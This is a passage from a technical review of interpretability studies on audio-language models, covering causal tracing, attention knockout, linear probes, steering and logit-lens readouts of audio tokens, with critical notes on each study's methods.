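Models tend to be more accurate on attributes they resolve in earlier layers. The correlation between layer depth and accuracy is −0.75 for DeSTA2. For the two Qwen models, it is −0.41 and −0.49, and reaches statistical significance only when gender is excluded (−0.92 and −0.88). Yang and colleagues suggest that early resolution leaves more layers to refine the answer. But each correlation rests on three or four attributes, and harder attributes could both resolve later and produce more errors. The threshold used to find the critical layer also adds slightly to the correlation, since a score that rises slowly crosses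 it later. If one attribute's score climbs from 20 to 90 percent over ten layers and another's from 20 to 40, the second has a critical layer about half a layer deeper.

If later layers lose information, putting some of it back should help. The researchers tried this on DeSTA2's weakest attribute, animal sounds. On 100 clips, they found the layer *l* with the highest score among wrongly answered clips. On the other 400, they added that layer's last-token vector to the one five layers later:

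*h*ₗ₊₅ ← *h*ₗ₊₅ + λ*h*ₗ.

With λ = 1.25, accuracy rose by 16.3 percent in relative terms, or about 3 percentage points, since DeSTA2 originally named only about 19 percent of the animals correctly. The chosen layer did better than random layers over a wide range of λ. The researchers compared values of λ on the same 400 clips, which tends to inflate the result for the best one.

The researchers also tested whether the last token gets its information directly from the audio or through earlier words in the prompt. In "The speaker's gender is", scores in the final layers were usually lower for "gender" than for "is". When the researchers blocked only the last token from attending to the audio, scores and accuracy fell notably in most cases. In these models, the earlier words evidently don't carry enough information from the audio, so the last token has to attend to it directly.

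### Restoring parts of a silent run

Chen, Huang and Lee (2026), in *Causal Tracing of Audio-Text Fusion in Large Audio Language Models*, studied the same attributes and clips by intervention. Their models included the three from AudioLens, along with DeSTA2.5 and Voxtral. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the recording, save its activations and note the probability of the correct answer, *P*(clean).
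2. Replace the recording with silence of the same length and note the new probability, *P*(corrupted).
3. Run the silent version again, but replace selected activations with those saved in step 1. The probability is now *P*(patched).
4. Calculate the recovery rate, [*P*(patched) − *P*(corrupted)] / [*P*(clean) − *P*(corrupted)].

If the three probabilities are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.65, the patch has recovered 0.45 of the lost 0.6, a rate of 0.75.

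In layer-wise tracing, Chen and colleagues restored all the text positions at one layer and left the audio positions silent. The recovery rate indicates how much of the necessary information has reached the text positions by that layer. In the two DeSTA models, it rose gradually and levelled off after layer 15 for most attributes. In Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, it stayed near zero through the early layers and rose sharply in the final third of the network, around layers 18 to 31. In Voxtral, it peaked much earlier than in the other models for emotion and gender. They call these patterns progressive, late and early fusion, respectively.

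They conclude that the Qwen models process sound and text independently in most of their layers, and suggest that developers could save computation by using the early layers only for text. The experiment doesn't test whether this would work, and later layers may depend on the early layers' processing of the audio tokens. Recovery can also be low even after text positions have collected information, because the restored positions still attend to the silent audio in every later layer. DeSTA2's gradual rise may come partly from its transcript, which can reveal a clip's language as ordinary text.

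Silence can also distort the results because a model may have a preferred answer for a silent clip, just as Whisper has stock phrases. Silence would then not be the neutral baseline that Chen and colleagues describe. The preferred answer probably hardly varies, because the prompt for each attribute stays the same. The researchers excluded every clip whose correct answer the model also gave for silence, so if a model always answers "male" to silence, the gender results come entirely from female speakers. Repeating the test with another corruption, such as a recording of the opposite gender, would help. The experiment on "white lice" used white noise, and *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) sets the spectrogram features to zero and restores the audio positions instead of the text positions.

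### The last token and the answer options

Chen and colleagues also restored one text position at a time. The last token, which they call an information bottleneck, had the highest recovery rate in every model. This is partly inevitable because the model computes its answer from the last token's final vector, so restoring that vector has to bring back the original probability. The lower rates elsewhere are more informative, though restoring single positions would miss information spread across several words.

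The words listing the possible answers were a partial exception. Restoring these words in the middle layers produced a local peak in recovery for animals in the Qwen models, and a similar effect for languages in the DeSTA models and Voxtral. Chen and colleagues interpret these positions as queries that cause the model to retrieve the relevant sound.

A simpler possible explanation is that when the model processes the option "cat", attention to the audio adds a signal that this option fits the sound, which the last token can read later. Restoring the signal would then raise the probability of "cat" without triggering any further retrieval. Restoring the option words and then blocking the last token's access to the audio could distinguish the two accounts. If the recovery persisted, the words would be supplying the information themselves. *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language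 Model Runs* (2026) also gives some reason for caution about queries, since different questions about the same spoken passage drew attention to largely the same audio tokens, although a model can extract different information from the same tokens.

### Blocking the paths to the answer

Attention knockout removes a path instead of restoring a state. Before the softmax, the researcher sets the attention scores from chosen reading positions to chosen source positions to minus infinity, which makes the corresponding weights zero. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct or Mediated?*, blocked three paths, each in five consecutive layers at a time:

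| Path | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Audio to prompt | The prompt's tokens cannot read the audio |
| Audio to answer | The generated tokens cannot read the audio |
| Prompt to answer | The generated tokens cannot read the prompt |

The models tested were Audio-Flamingo-Next, MiMo-Audio, Step-Audio-R1 and Qwen3-Omni. They transcribed LibriSpeech recordings and answered multiple-choice questions from MMAU, a benchmark covering speech, everyday sounds and music.

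For transcription, blocking the path from audio to answer generally raised the word error rate most, though in Step-Audio-R1 blocking the path from prompt to answer also had a large effect. For question answering, the audio-to-prompt and prompt-to-answer paths generally mattered more than the direct path from audio to answer. The audio-to-prompt path tended to matter in earlier layers and the prompt-to-answer path in later ones, which is consistent with information passing from the audio to the prompt and then to the answer.

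Knockout also increases the attention paid to the remaining tokens. Suppose a token gives 50 percent of its attention to audio, 30 percent to the question and 20 percent to other text. Blocking the audio raises the other shares to 60 and 40 percent, and the answer may change because the token now receives twice as much from the text. A small effect may only mean that the information arrives through another layer or path.

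Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a substitute path in *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*. They asked Qwen2.5-Omni to describe the sound in videos and blocked its generated text from attending to the audio in nine layers at a time. When the sound matched the picture, description quality fell by only about 10 percent, because the model could infer the sounds from the picture. When the researchers replaced the soundtrack with an unrelated one, the same block cut quality by up to about half, with the largest drop when it was applied to the final layers.

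### Whether the two findings conflict

AudioLens found that the last token needs direct access to the audio, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that question answering depends more on a path through the prompt. Much of this disagreement may come from how the studies label the last token, which ends the prompt but is also used to predict the first token of the answer. AudioLens treats this token's access to the audio as direct. Zhang and colleagues define the answer as the generated tokens, so the same access would count as audio moving into the prompt.

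This matters particularly for multiple-choice questions. If the answer is a single letter, the model predicts it before generating any tokens, so blocking audio from the generated tokens cannot change it. In a 20-token transcript, the model predicts 19 of the tokens from positions that the block affects. The strong effect of the direct path on transcription could come partly from the length of the output. Output length can't be the whole explanation, because blocking the prompt-to-answer path did reduce accuracy on questions. Either the models wrote more than one token or the researchers also blocked the position that predicts the first one, but the paper doesn't specify which.

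The task probably matters too, since Zhang and colleagues found a difference between tasks within the same four models. Each word of a transcript depends on a different moment of the recording, so it makes sense for the decoder to return to the audio at every step. A question often needs only one fact, which the model can gather at the prompt tokens before it starts to answer. Differences between models are harder to assess, because none of the four appears in AudioLens or in the causal tracing study. Those two studies share three models and their results are consistent, since the answer becomes recoverable at the last token and that token needs direct access to the audio. Knocking out the last prompt token separately from the rest of the prompt, on both tasks and in both sets of models, would settle most of the question.

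### Attributes that are decodable when answers are wrong

Zhang and colleagues also tested question answering on two clips joined without a pause, asking which sounds they contained, in what order, and in which clip a given sound occurred. All four models recognized the individual clips with 85 to 98 percent accuracy. On the joined clips, three of them scored between 35 and 67 percent, while Qwen3-Omni scored between 83 and 89 percent. Joining speech clips raised word error rates in transcription by at most 1.3 percentage points. Several of the questions require the model to identify where one clip ends and the next begins, but transcription doesn't.

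The researchers then trained linear probes on the average vector of the prompt tokens, with separate probes for the front and back clips. The probes' best accuracies ranged from 67 to 90 percent, so information about the attributes was still present. But many of the questions require both attributes. If the two probes are each right 80 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are right only 64 percent of the time. The table compares the models' accuracy on joined clips with the square of the best average probe accuracy, both in percent.

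| Model | Spoken commands: answers, probes | Music genres: answers, probes | Everyday sounds: answers, probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio-Flamingo-Next | 44, 65 | 35, 81 | 54, 67 |
| MiMo-Audio | 41, 71 | 45, 64 | 53, 56 |
| Step-Audio-R1 | 56, 75 | 40, 45 | 67, 62 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 89, 61 | 83, 63 | 83, 66 |

The comparison is rough because the models chose from a few options while the probes chose from every class. By this comparison, Audio-Flamingo-Next clearly fails to use information about music genres that its prompt tokens contain. For everyday sounds, the gap between the probes and the answers almost vanishes in MiMo-Audio, and Qwen3-Omni answers more accurately than the probes. The knockout results can't show where the failure occurs, because that experiment mainly used ordinary questions that the models answered correctly.

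Other attributes produce much larger gaps. In *Beyond the Transcript* (2026), a probe on layer 4 of Gemma-4 12B answered a question about pitch with 97.9 percent accuracy, while the model itself was right 49.4 percent of the time, no better than guessing. Later layers held less information about pitch. The model identified which word a speaker had prolonged only 37.1 percent of the time (guessing gives 25), even though a probe on its last layer was right 96.2 percent of the time. A model can therefore answer wrongly either because its later layers lose information or because it doesn't use information that is still there.

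### Pushing a model towards an answer

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, measured how much of the available information reaches the answer. They used recordings in which the words were the same or nearly so and only the intonation or emotion differed. For each model, they compared its performance with the audio to its performance with only a transcript, and with a transcript that states the tone in words. The share recovered is

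(audio − transcript) / (transcript with cue − transcript).

Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4 and Audio Flamingo 3 recovered 30 to 36 percent when telling questions from statements. DeSTA2.5 recovered nothing because it answered "statement" for every clip, although a linear probe at a late layer separated the two classes perfectly. Seven of the 11 combinations of model and dataset followed this pattern, in which the model represents the tone but underuses it.

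The researchers next steered the last token at a late layer with mean-difference vectors. In Qwen2.5-Omni, a vector pointing from neutral to angry speech raised the share of angry clips that the model called angry from 36.6 to 100 percent. But when the steering was strong enough, the model also called some neutral clips angry. Near the end of the network, the last token's activation largely determines the next word, so adding a direction associated with "angry" could produce that word without improving the model's use of the recording. Peng and Nuchged therefore call the effect a directional bias, not a selective recovery of the right answer.

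A probe may also decode information that the model does not use to answer. *Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) found directions from which a probe could decode the emotion of new speakers, but replacing the activations along those directions usually had little effect on the answers. The experiments replaced activations along only four directions at a time, so they could have missed information spread across more directions.

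### When text contradicts the sound

A model may also underuse audio because other input competes with it. *Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) reports that a probe identified a speaker's gender perfectly from Qwen2-Audio's encoder, but that text contributed about 18 times as much as audio to the model's output when the two disagreed.

Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins the Conflict?*, gave Qwen2-Audio and Ultravox a spoken sentence and a written one that contradicted it, such as "closed stations" and "open stations", and had the models choose between them. They identified the attention heads and neurons most important for each kind of input, then replaced the activations of the text components, at the text positions, with their averages. On sentences that differed in an adjective, this raised the share of cases in which Qwen2-Audio followed the audio from 33 to 82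 percent. Cho and colleagues conclude that the text components actively suppress the audio. But these components also process the written sentence, so disabling them removes the evidence for the written version, and the model might then choose the audio even if nothing had suppressed it.

They also copied audio-token vectors from late layers back into earlier ones, which gives the model a second chance to use them. This raised the rate at which Qwen2-Audio followed the audio from 30 to 46 percent, averaged over eight languages. They aimed for 50 percent because it would suggest that the model balanced the two inputs, but random guessing would also produce 50 percent.

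Glazer, Aharon and Fetaya (2026), in *Are Audio-Language Models Listening?*, used a stricter measure, accuracy on ordinary MMAU questions. From Qwen2-Audio's 1,024 attention heads, they selected the 20 whose attention to the audio at the last prompt token best predicted whether the answer would be right. These heads lie in layers 14 to 26, which overlap the depth where causal tracing found late fusion. They ran each question once with the recording and once with silence, averaged the difference between the two runs over the layers containing the selected heads, and added a multiple of this average to the last token's final vector.

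Accuracy rose from 49.20 to 57.25 percent, compared with a gain of 2.2 points with randomly chosen heads. This edit amplifies whatever difference the recording makes, whereas the push towards "angry" favored a particular answer in advance. The gain is therefore better evidence that Qwen2-Audio gives too little weight to the audio.

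## Reading out the content of audio tokens

Researchers can also apply the logit lens at the positions of the audio tokens to see which words the vectors there most resemble. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* does this for Qwen3-Omni, whose language model has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. The researchers call it a base model, but they used the Instruct version, which was trained to follow instructions.

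### Words in the middle layers

At each audio position and layer, the researchers ranked every token in the vocabulary by its logit-lens probability. In their main example, a clip comes with a written question about which president had to resign. Qwen3-Omni's own transcript of the clip is garbled, and its caption mentions only politicians in general. Yet the lens ranks "water" and "gate" first at neighbouring audio positions, and "scandal", "president" and "Nixon" first in early or middle layers, before the model has written anything. The researchers concede that the failed transcript doesn't rule out that someone said these words in the clip.

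The audio tokens come before the question and its answer options, and each token attends only to earlier ones. So although "Nixon" is one of the printed options, the model can't have copied it from there, and the readout can't be an answer to the question. The recording evidently leads the model to represent Nixon regardless of the question.

Only 4 to 30 percent of audio positions showed the relevant concept in the middle layers. Across ten clips, the relevant concept appeared in 1 to 34 percent of the middle-layer readouts, while ten unrelated words, such as "banana", appeared in 0.12 percent.

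### The same question with a different sound

Some words rank high whatever the recording, so a high rank alone doesn't show that the sound caused it. As a control, the researchers kept the question and options the same but replaced the recording with another clip of the same category or with silence. For each group of layers, they took the best rank that each of the four options reached at any audio position, and counted the highest-ranked option as the readout's choice. The table gives the balanced accuracy of these choices; chance is 25%.

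| Layers | Real clip | Another clip | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (before 17) | 41.0 | 31.8 | 38.0 |
| Middle (17–38) | 40.0 | 32.2 | 21.8 |
| Late (after 38) | 48.9 | 26.3 | 34.7 |

The real clip's advantage over silence was largest in the middle layers, at 18.2 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 3.0 points in the early layers. But even the wrong clip beat silence by 10.4 points in the middle layers, so only 7.8 points depended on having the right clip. The particular recording mattered most in the late layers, where the real clip had its largest advantage over the wrong one.

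The median rank of the correct answer was 2,297 with the real clip and 26,241 with silence. The sound clearly moves the correct answer up the ranking, but for a typical clip it is still not among the top few words. The researchers chose the 140 test clips because their answers have a distinctive first token, and they warn that their numbers "are controls, not benchmark scores". In a repeat on Qwen2.5-Omni, which has a different architecture, the gap from silence was also small in the early layers and large in the middle ones.

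### Several languages, and details missing from captions

The lens often shows the same concept in several languages. For one music clip, it gave words for music in English, Chinese, Spanish, German and Italian, although the clip and prompt were entirely in English. Across 863,770 readouts from 948 clips, the top word was English in 52.6 percent and Chinese in 38.5 percent. The Chinese word for music ranked first on 30 percent of music clips and 6 percent of other clips, so the lens doesn't simply rank it highly for all audio.

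The researchers conclude that the model represents the concept independently of any language. Translations may have similar rows in the output matrix, in which case a single direction would raise all of them. This would fit the conclusion, but the five words for music would then not be five separate pieces of evidence. The 38.5 percent also includes irrelevant readouts, so it isn't the share of relevant concepts that appear in Chinese.

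To test what audio adds to a written description, the researchers ran each clip through Qwen3-Omni twice, once as audio and once as a caption the model had written. For a roaring sound, "lion" appeared across the middle layers of the audio run, and the model answered correctly, but from the caption it answered "wolf". Among 27 clips on which the two runs disagreed, the right speaker role, such as "priest", appeared in 24 of the audio runs and 19 of the caption runs. Of 39 emotional states that appeared in the audio runs, 33 were absent from the caption runs, partly because the researchers had asked the model to leave emotion out of the captions.

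Audio input does not always give a model an advantage over text. In spoken trivia questions, for example, the words contain everything the model needs. Among 87 questions that Qwen3-Omni answered correctly from text but wrongly from speech, the answer appeared in the middle layers in 83 percent of the text runs and 62 percent of the speech runs.

### Patching and deleting layers

To test whether the answer depends on the audio tokens, the researchers took ten clips that Qwen3-Omni got wrong when they zeroed the sound. They then restored the vectors at the audio positions from the original run. This brought back the right answer for all ten clips when done in the early layers, nine in the middle layers, and none in the late layers, so the information needed for the answer must already have passed to the rest of the model by the late layers. However, each patch restored whole vectors, so the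 test doesn't show that the model used the part of the vector that the lens decodes as a word.

These results are compatible with causal tracing of Qwen-Audio and Qwen2-Audio, where the necessary information reached the text positions only in the final third of the network. A concept can be readable at the audio positions well before it reaches the text positions. In Qwen3-Omni, restoring the text positions in the middle layers also recovered nine of the ten answers. But that group of layers extends to layer 38, about 80 percent of the way through the network, so the transfer may still happen fairly late.

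The researchers also deleted one layer at a time, passing its input straight to the next, and measured accuracy on 40 clips. Deleting the first layer cost 65 percentage points, while deleting any interior layer cost at most 10, or four clips. For a clip about the Kennedy assassination, they tracked three abilities separately:

| Ability | Deletions that removed it |
|---|---|
| Forming the concept "assassination" from the sound | Layer 0 or 1 |
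| Recalling the answer, "Dallas" | None |
| Writing a valid answer | Layer 47 |

They infer that recall is spread across the interior layers. The effects of skipping a single layer could also be small because the residual stream still carries everything that earlier layers added. Deleting groups of neighbouring layers would be a stronger test.

### A language model without an audio encoder

Qwen3-Omni's audio tokens pass through an encoder before they reach the language model, so the lens can't show whether the encoder or the language model identified a sound as a roar. Gemma 4 12B removes this ambiguity by using a single linear projection to convert each 40-millisecond piece of audio to a token (Google DeepMind, *Gemma 4 Technical Report*, 2026). Each piece consists of 640 measurements of the sound wave. *LLM can Read Spectrogram* (2026) describes a similar design that projects a log-mel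 spectrogram, rather than the raw waveform, into the language model.

Gemma 4 12B has a word error rate of 5.3 percent on German and 3.0 percent on Italian in the FLEURS collection. Its speech translation scores are close to those of Gemma 4 E4B, which has a 305-million-parameter encoder but a much smaller language model. The layers of a large language model can evidently replace an audio encoder, though this may use some of their capacity.

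*Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model* (Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues, 2026) used the TIMIT corpus to train linear probes on the projected tokens and on the output of each of Gemma's 48 layers. It tested the probes only on speakers absent from the training data, except when identifying speakers. It also trained every probe on shuffled labels as a control. Scores are the share of variance explained (R²) for pitch and loudness, accuracy for speaker identity, and F1 for the other properties.

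| Property | Best layer | Best score | Layers within 5% of the best | Score at layer 48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 4 | 0.93 | 3–4 | 0.24 |
| Loudness | 5 | 0.94 | 2–7 | 0.03 |
| Speaker identity | 6 | 0.997 | 3–8 | 0.004 |
| Voicing | 7 | 0.87 | 2–13 | 0.62 |
| Gender | 8 | 0.998 | 1–33 | 0.998 |
| Dialect region | 10 | 0.25 | 8–10 | Not reported |
| Phone identity, 57 classes | 11 | 0.65 | 8–11 | 0.08 |
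| Start of a word | 11 | 0.76 | 8–12 | Not reported |

Before the first layer, the probes could recover neither pitch (R² of −0.02) nor phones (F1 of 0.04). This is expected, because the input at that point is a linear projection of the audio samples. Turning a sound wave upside down reverses the sign of any weighted sum of its samples but leaves the pitch unchanged, so a linear probe can recover almost nothing about pitch from these sums. By layer 4, Gemma has transformed the samples so that pitch is easy to read out.

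Acoustic properties come first and phones later, as in dedicated speech encoders. But Gemma's phone score peaks less than a quarter of the way through its layers, compared with three-quarters in HuBERT, and falls to 0.13 by layer 24. The first dozen layers may therefore do much of what an encoder would, leaving the rest for language. Rahul and colleagues caution that layer numbers in such different models aren't directly comparable, and the wide ranges in the table make the exact order uncertain.

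Word starts are also easiest to detect around layer 11. A probe could distinguish them from phone boundaries within a word with an F1 of 0.85, so it was detecting more than a change in sound. But the probe may have used stress or typical first sounds, and the study did not test for word identity, so it doesn't show whether Gemma converts phones into written words.

### Internal transcripts

The best evidence for an internal transcript comes from models that both take in and produce speech. They are trained on sentences in which codes for short pieces of sound replace some of the words. *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026) applied the logit lens to the speech positions of one such model, which was based on Llama 3.2 and had never been trained to transcribe speech. Speech codes had the highest probability in the first few layers, text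 tokens did from about layer 2 to layer 25, and speech codes did again in the last three.

A spoken word counted as recovered if it was among the top ten candidates at any of its positions in any layer. By this generous rule, the lens recovered 62 percent of words, and a linear probe recovered 88 percent. Words of similar frequency that were absent from the audio scored much lower. The readout sometimes changed as a word was spoken, so that "white" first appeared as "why" and "kingdom" as "king". For unfinished statements such as "The capital of the United Kingdom is", the answer was among the top ten in 42 percent of cases.

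Sternberg and colleagues also trained versions of the Llama model with different data to find out where the transcript comes from:

| Starting point | Training data | Spoken words recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Text model | One-third mixed sentences | 48.8% |
| Text model | Two-thirds mixed sentences | 49.1% |
| Text model | Five-sixths mixed sentences | 2.7% |
| Text model | Separate speech and text | 3.8% |
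| Random weights | One-third mixed sentences | 2.2% |

The transcript appeared only when the model already knew written language and trained on a moderate share of mixed sentences. This makes sense because continuing a half-spoken sentence in text is easier if the spoken words are already in a text-like form. The collapse at five-sixths is harder to explain, but Sternberg and colleagues suggest the model may have seen too little unmixed speech and text.

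The transcripts decoded from audio-language models that only write text are weaker. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) decoded the layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio and measured the share of decoded tokens that occurred in the true transcript. The share was about 1 percent at layer 16 in both models. It rose to 34 percent at layer 31 in Ultravox and peaked at 23 percent at layer 28 in Qwen2-Audio.

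Billa then gave this text to a separate copy of Ultravox's language model to test whether the text was enough to explain Ultravox's answers. On sorting news by topic, the copy gave nearly the same answers as Ultravox, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.94 out of 1. On classifying sentiment as positive or negative, it was right only 51 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for Ultravox. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, but sentiment can depend on a single "not". The lens must therefore miss some of the information Ultravox has about the words.

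The lens can also pick up predicted words that have not been spoken. *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) applies it to a model that can listen and speak at the same time. After a user said "pros and", the lens showed "con" and "cons" in the middle layers.

### Speech and text across layers

Researchers can also test for a text-like form without decoding any words, by comparing a model's vectors for the same question in speech and in writing. Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, used centered kernel alignment (CKA). They matched each written token with the audio positions where a voice says it. Let *K* be the table of similarities between all pairs of speech vectors and *L* the same table for the text vectors, both after centering. Then

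CKA = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / √(Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · Σ *L*ᵢⱼ²).

The score is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, speech and text aligned well in a broad band of middle layers, but in Qwen2-Audio the alignment was weak throughout. This may be one reason Qwen2-Audio's internal transcript is harder to read than Ultravox's, though Hsu and colleagues did not test Ultravox.

Although its speech and text representations aligned well, Qwen2.5-Omni answered 72.7 percent of a set of reasoning questions correctly from text and 59.9 percent from speech. CKA may explain part of this discrepancy, because rotating all the speech vectors together leaves the score unchanged. Speech vectors can therefore match text perfectly by this measure and still point in directions that later layers don't process as text.

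Training experiments also suggest that speech and text are best aligned in the middle layers. *Which Speech Representation Better Matches Text-Native Reasoning?* (2026) reports that training a model to align them at the middle layer raised performance by 7.4 points, whereas aligning them at the input lowered it by 1.6. But *Do Spoken Language Models Hear Speech as They Read Text?* (2026) finds that very strong alignment can make speech and text more similar without improving results, possibly because it removes useful information about the voice.

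### Whether the model uses a readable word

Billa tried to show that models need their internal text by erasing it. He removed the directions that predicted the first word of an utterance from nine layers at once, and accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.3 percent on every task in both models. Removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy on news topics only from 82.9 to 78.9 percent.

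However, two of the tasks had only two possible answers, so a model that had lost only the spoken words could still guess correctly about half the time. A score near zero means it had stopped giving valid answers. The erasure also applied to the tokens the model was writing, which may have damaged its ability to write at all. Erasing random directions is a weak control for this damage because those directions may account for much less of the variation in the activations.

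Interventions on smaller components are more informative. In *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found neurons in three models that represent attributes such as emotion or gender in both audio and text. Deactivating or steering these neurons affected the models' predictions. For the roaring clip, a similar test would replace the direction for "lion" with the one for "wolf" at the audio positions and leave the rest of each vector unchanged. If this changed the answer and random replacements of the same size did not, the model would be using the information the lens reads out.

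Information can also reach the end of the network in a form that the output layer decodes incorrectly. *Where Does the Sound Go?* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) connected several audio encoders to the same language model. With one version of Whisper as the encoder, probes identified musical instruments with 97 percent accuracy, but the model chose the right answer letter only 14 percent of the time. Retraining only the output matrix rows for the answer letters raised the model's accuracy by 30 to 42 percentage points on average, depending on the encoder.

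Jo and colleagues treat this as causal evidence that the failure lies in the output layer. But training those rows on a frozen model amounts to training another linear probe, this time at the position where the model answers. The result shows that information about the sound had reached that position, even though the original output layer could not turn it into the right letter.

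## Audio tokens compared with image tokens

Language models that accept images work much like those that accept audio, but use an image encoder instead of an audio encoder. Most methods for shortening these inputs come from work on images, and they work on audio only if the model processes audio tokens much as it processes image tokens.

### Differences before the language model runs

The number of tokens grows with resolution for an image and with length for a recording, according to *A Survey of Token Compression for Efficient Multimodal Large Language Models* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2025). LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied image-language model, turns each image into 576 tokens (*TrimTokenator*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025). Qwen2-Audio also uses 576 tokens for 23 seconds of sound.

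Audio tokens follow the order in which the sounds occurred. Image patches have no natural order, so the model processes them in a fixed sequence, such as row by row.

Images and audio are also redundant in different ways. Neighbouring patches of an image often show the same colour or texture, and successive video frames share a background. In audio, the redundancy comes mainly from silence and steady noise, while the important information may be very brief. The word "not" might last 200 milliseconds and take up five of Qwen2-Audio's tokens, while an object that fills a tenth of a picture covers about 58 of LLaVA's.

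### Share, attention per token and removal

Researchers use three measures of how much a model relies on one kind of input. Let *a*ⱼ be the fraction of attention that the text positions give to token *j*, and let input *m* have *N*ₘ tokens. Then

share: *S*ₘ = Σ *a*ⱼ (over the tokens of *m*),

attention per token: *S*ₘ / *N*ₘ,

removal effect: accuracy with all tokens − accuracy without *m*.

Suppose a prompt contains 1,000 audio tokens, 100 image tokens and some text. The text positions give 20 percent of their attention to the audio, 10 percent to the image and the rest to text. The audio gets twice as much attention as the image in total, but each image token gets five times as much as each audio token (0.1 percent versus 0.02 percent). Neither ratio determines how removing the audio or the image would affect accuracy. Deleting the audio might lower accuracy from 80 to 78 percent, and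 deleting the image might lower it from 80 to 45 percent.

Two studies of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni compared where the model's attention goes with the effect of blocking it. *From Senses to Decisions* (Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. Attention to the video jumped at layer 31 and stayed high through the last layer, but most of it went to attention sinks, a few tokens with unusually large vectors that attract attention without supplying much information. Blocking attention from the text to all video and audio in these layers changed accuracy only slightly, from 42.24 to 42.52 percent.

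When the model described videos instead, Selvakumar and colleagues found that attention to the picture did matter. In layers 0 to 5, 40 to 50 percent of the attention from generated words went to audio, but almost none did in later layers. The share going to the picture rose to between 20 and 40 percent in layers 15 to 30. When the soundtrack didn't match the picture, blocking access to the picture in the deeper layers improved the description of the sound. Suharitdamrong and colleagues suggest that this late attention to the picture may also have gone to sinks, but sinks alone would not easily explain the improvement.

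### Early attention to audio, images and video

In *Audio Token Attention Is Predictable Before the Language Model Runs*, Park, Li and Qiu measured attention in Qwen3-Omni-30B on 100 reading-comprehension passages in audio, 100 images from exam questions and 100 short video clips. The table shows the share of the text positions' attention that went to each kind of token at layer 2. The last column divides that share by the median number of tokens, which gives only a rough estimate because the image and video counts come from separate samples.

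| Input | Share of attention | Median tokens | Share per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 16.2% | 1,170 | 13.8% |
| Images | 3.6% | 286 | 12.6% |
| Video | 3.9% | 1,728 | 2.3% |

Audio also had the largest share in each of the first eight layers. Its lead over images at layer 2 comes mostly from its larger number of tokens, since the two are nearly equal per token. Token count doesn't explain its lead over video, because the videos had more tokens and still drew a quarter of the attention. All these figures come from one model, and the three kinds of input had different content and questions.

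*OmniZip* (Tao, Shao et al., 2025) also found more attention to audio than to video. In its attention maps, bright stripes appear at the audio positions in each short time window, while large areas of video stay dark. Tokens attend mostly to others in the same window, and attention to both inputs fades in deeper layers. The stripes may partly reflect token order, because Qwen2.5-Omni, the main model in these experiments, places audio after video within each window, closer to the tokens that follow.

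Tao and colleagues used this pattern to prune video more heavily than audio. With 45 percent of all tokens left, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni kept 99.1 percent of its average score. But it still kept 96.9 percent with a random 55 percent of the tokens, so a large share of the input was dispensable regardless of how the researchers chose the tokens.

### The same passage heard and shown

Park and colleagues compared audio and images with the same content by giving models 40 passages in three forms: a reading by a synthesized voice lasting up to 90 seconds, an image of the passage as a printed page, and ordinary text. The same multiple-choice question followed each version. Phi-4, a Microsoft model, did not receive the text version because it uses one adapter for sound, another for images, and neither for plain text.

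| Model | Form | Median tokens | Share at layer 2 | Share per token | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | Speech | 1,170 | 10.2% | 0.0087% | 32 of 40 |
| | Page | 1,080 | 4.4% | 0.0041% | 31 of 40 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.9% | 0.0806% | 33 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | Speech | 2,250 | 23.2% | 0.0103% | 29 of 40 |
| | Page | 1,426 | 10.8% | 0.0077% | 30 of 40 |
| | Text | 318 | 25.0% | 0.0780% | 30 of 40 |
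| Phi-4 | Speech | 1,125 | 11.7% | 0.0104% | 30 of 40 |
| | Page | 1,792 | 10.6% | 0.0059% | 31 of 40 |

For a typical passage, speech received 2.3 times the page's share of attention in Qwen3-Omni and 2.1 times in Qwen2.5-Omni, and its share was larger on every passage in both models. In Phi-4 the ratio was only 1.1, so the twofold lead in share appeared in only one model family.

Qwen3-Omni provides the cleanest comparison because the speech and the page have almost the same number of tokens. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the speech has 58 percent more tokens than the page, which accounts for much of its lead in attention, and an audio token gets only about 1.3 times as much attention as a page token. In Phi-4, the page has 59 percent more tokens than the speech, and an audio token gets 1.8 times as much attention as a page token. With the content held fixed, audio gets more early attention per token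 in all three models, by an amount that varies.

The extra attention did not produce better answers. The models did about as well with the page as with the recording, so this experiment gives no reason to think they use speech more than print. A page of print is also an unusual image, and the tokens of a photograph, which has no words to read, might attract attention differently.

The average text token received 9.2 times as much attention as the average speech token in Qwen3-Omni and 7.5 times as much in Qwen2.5-Omni. In Qwen2.5-Omni, almost all of this difference came from token count, since the passage received nearly the same total share of attention in both forms but had seven times as many tokens as speech. In Qwen3-Omni, the text version also received a larger total share.

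### Why early pruning harms audio

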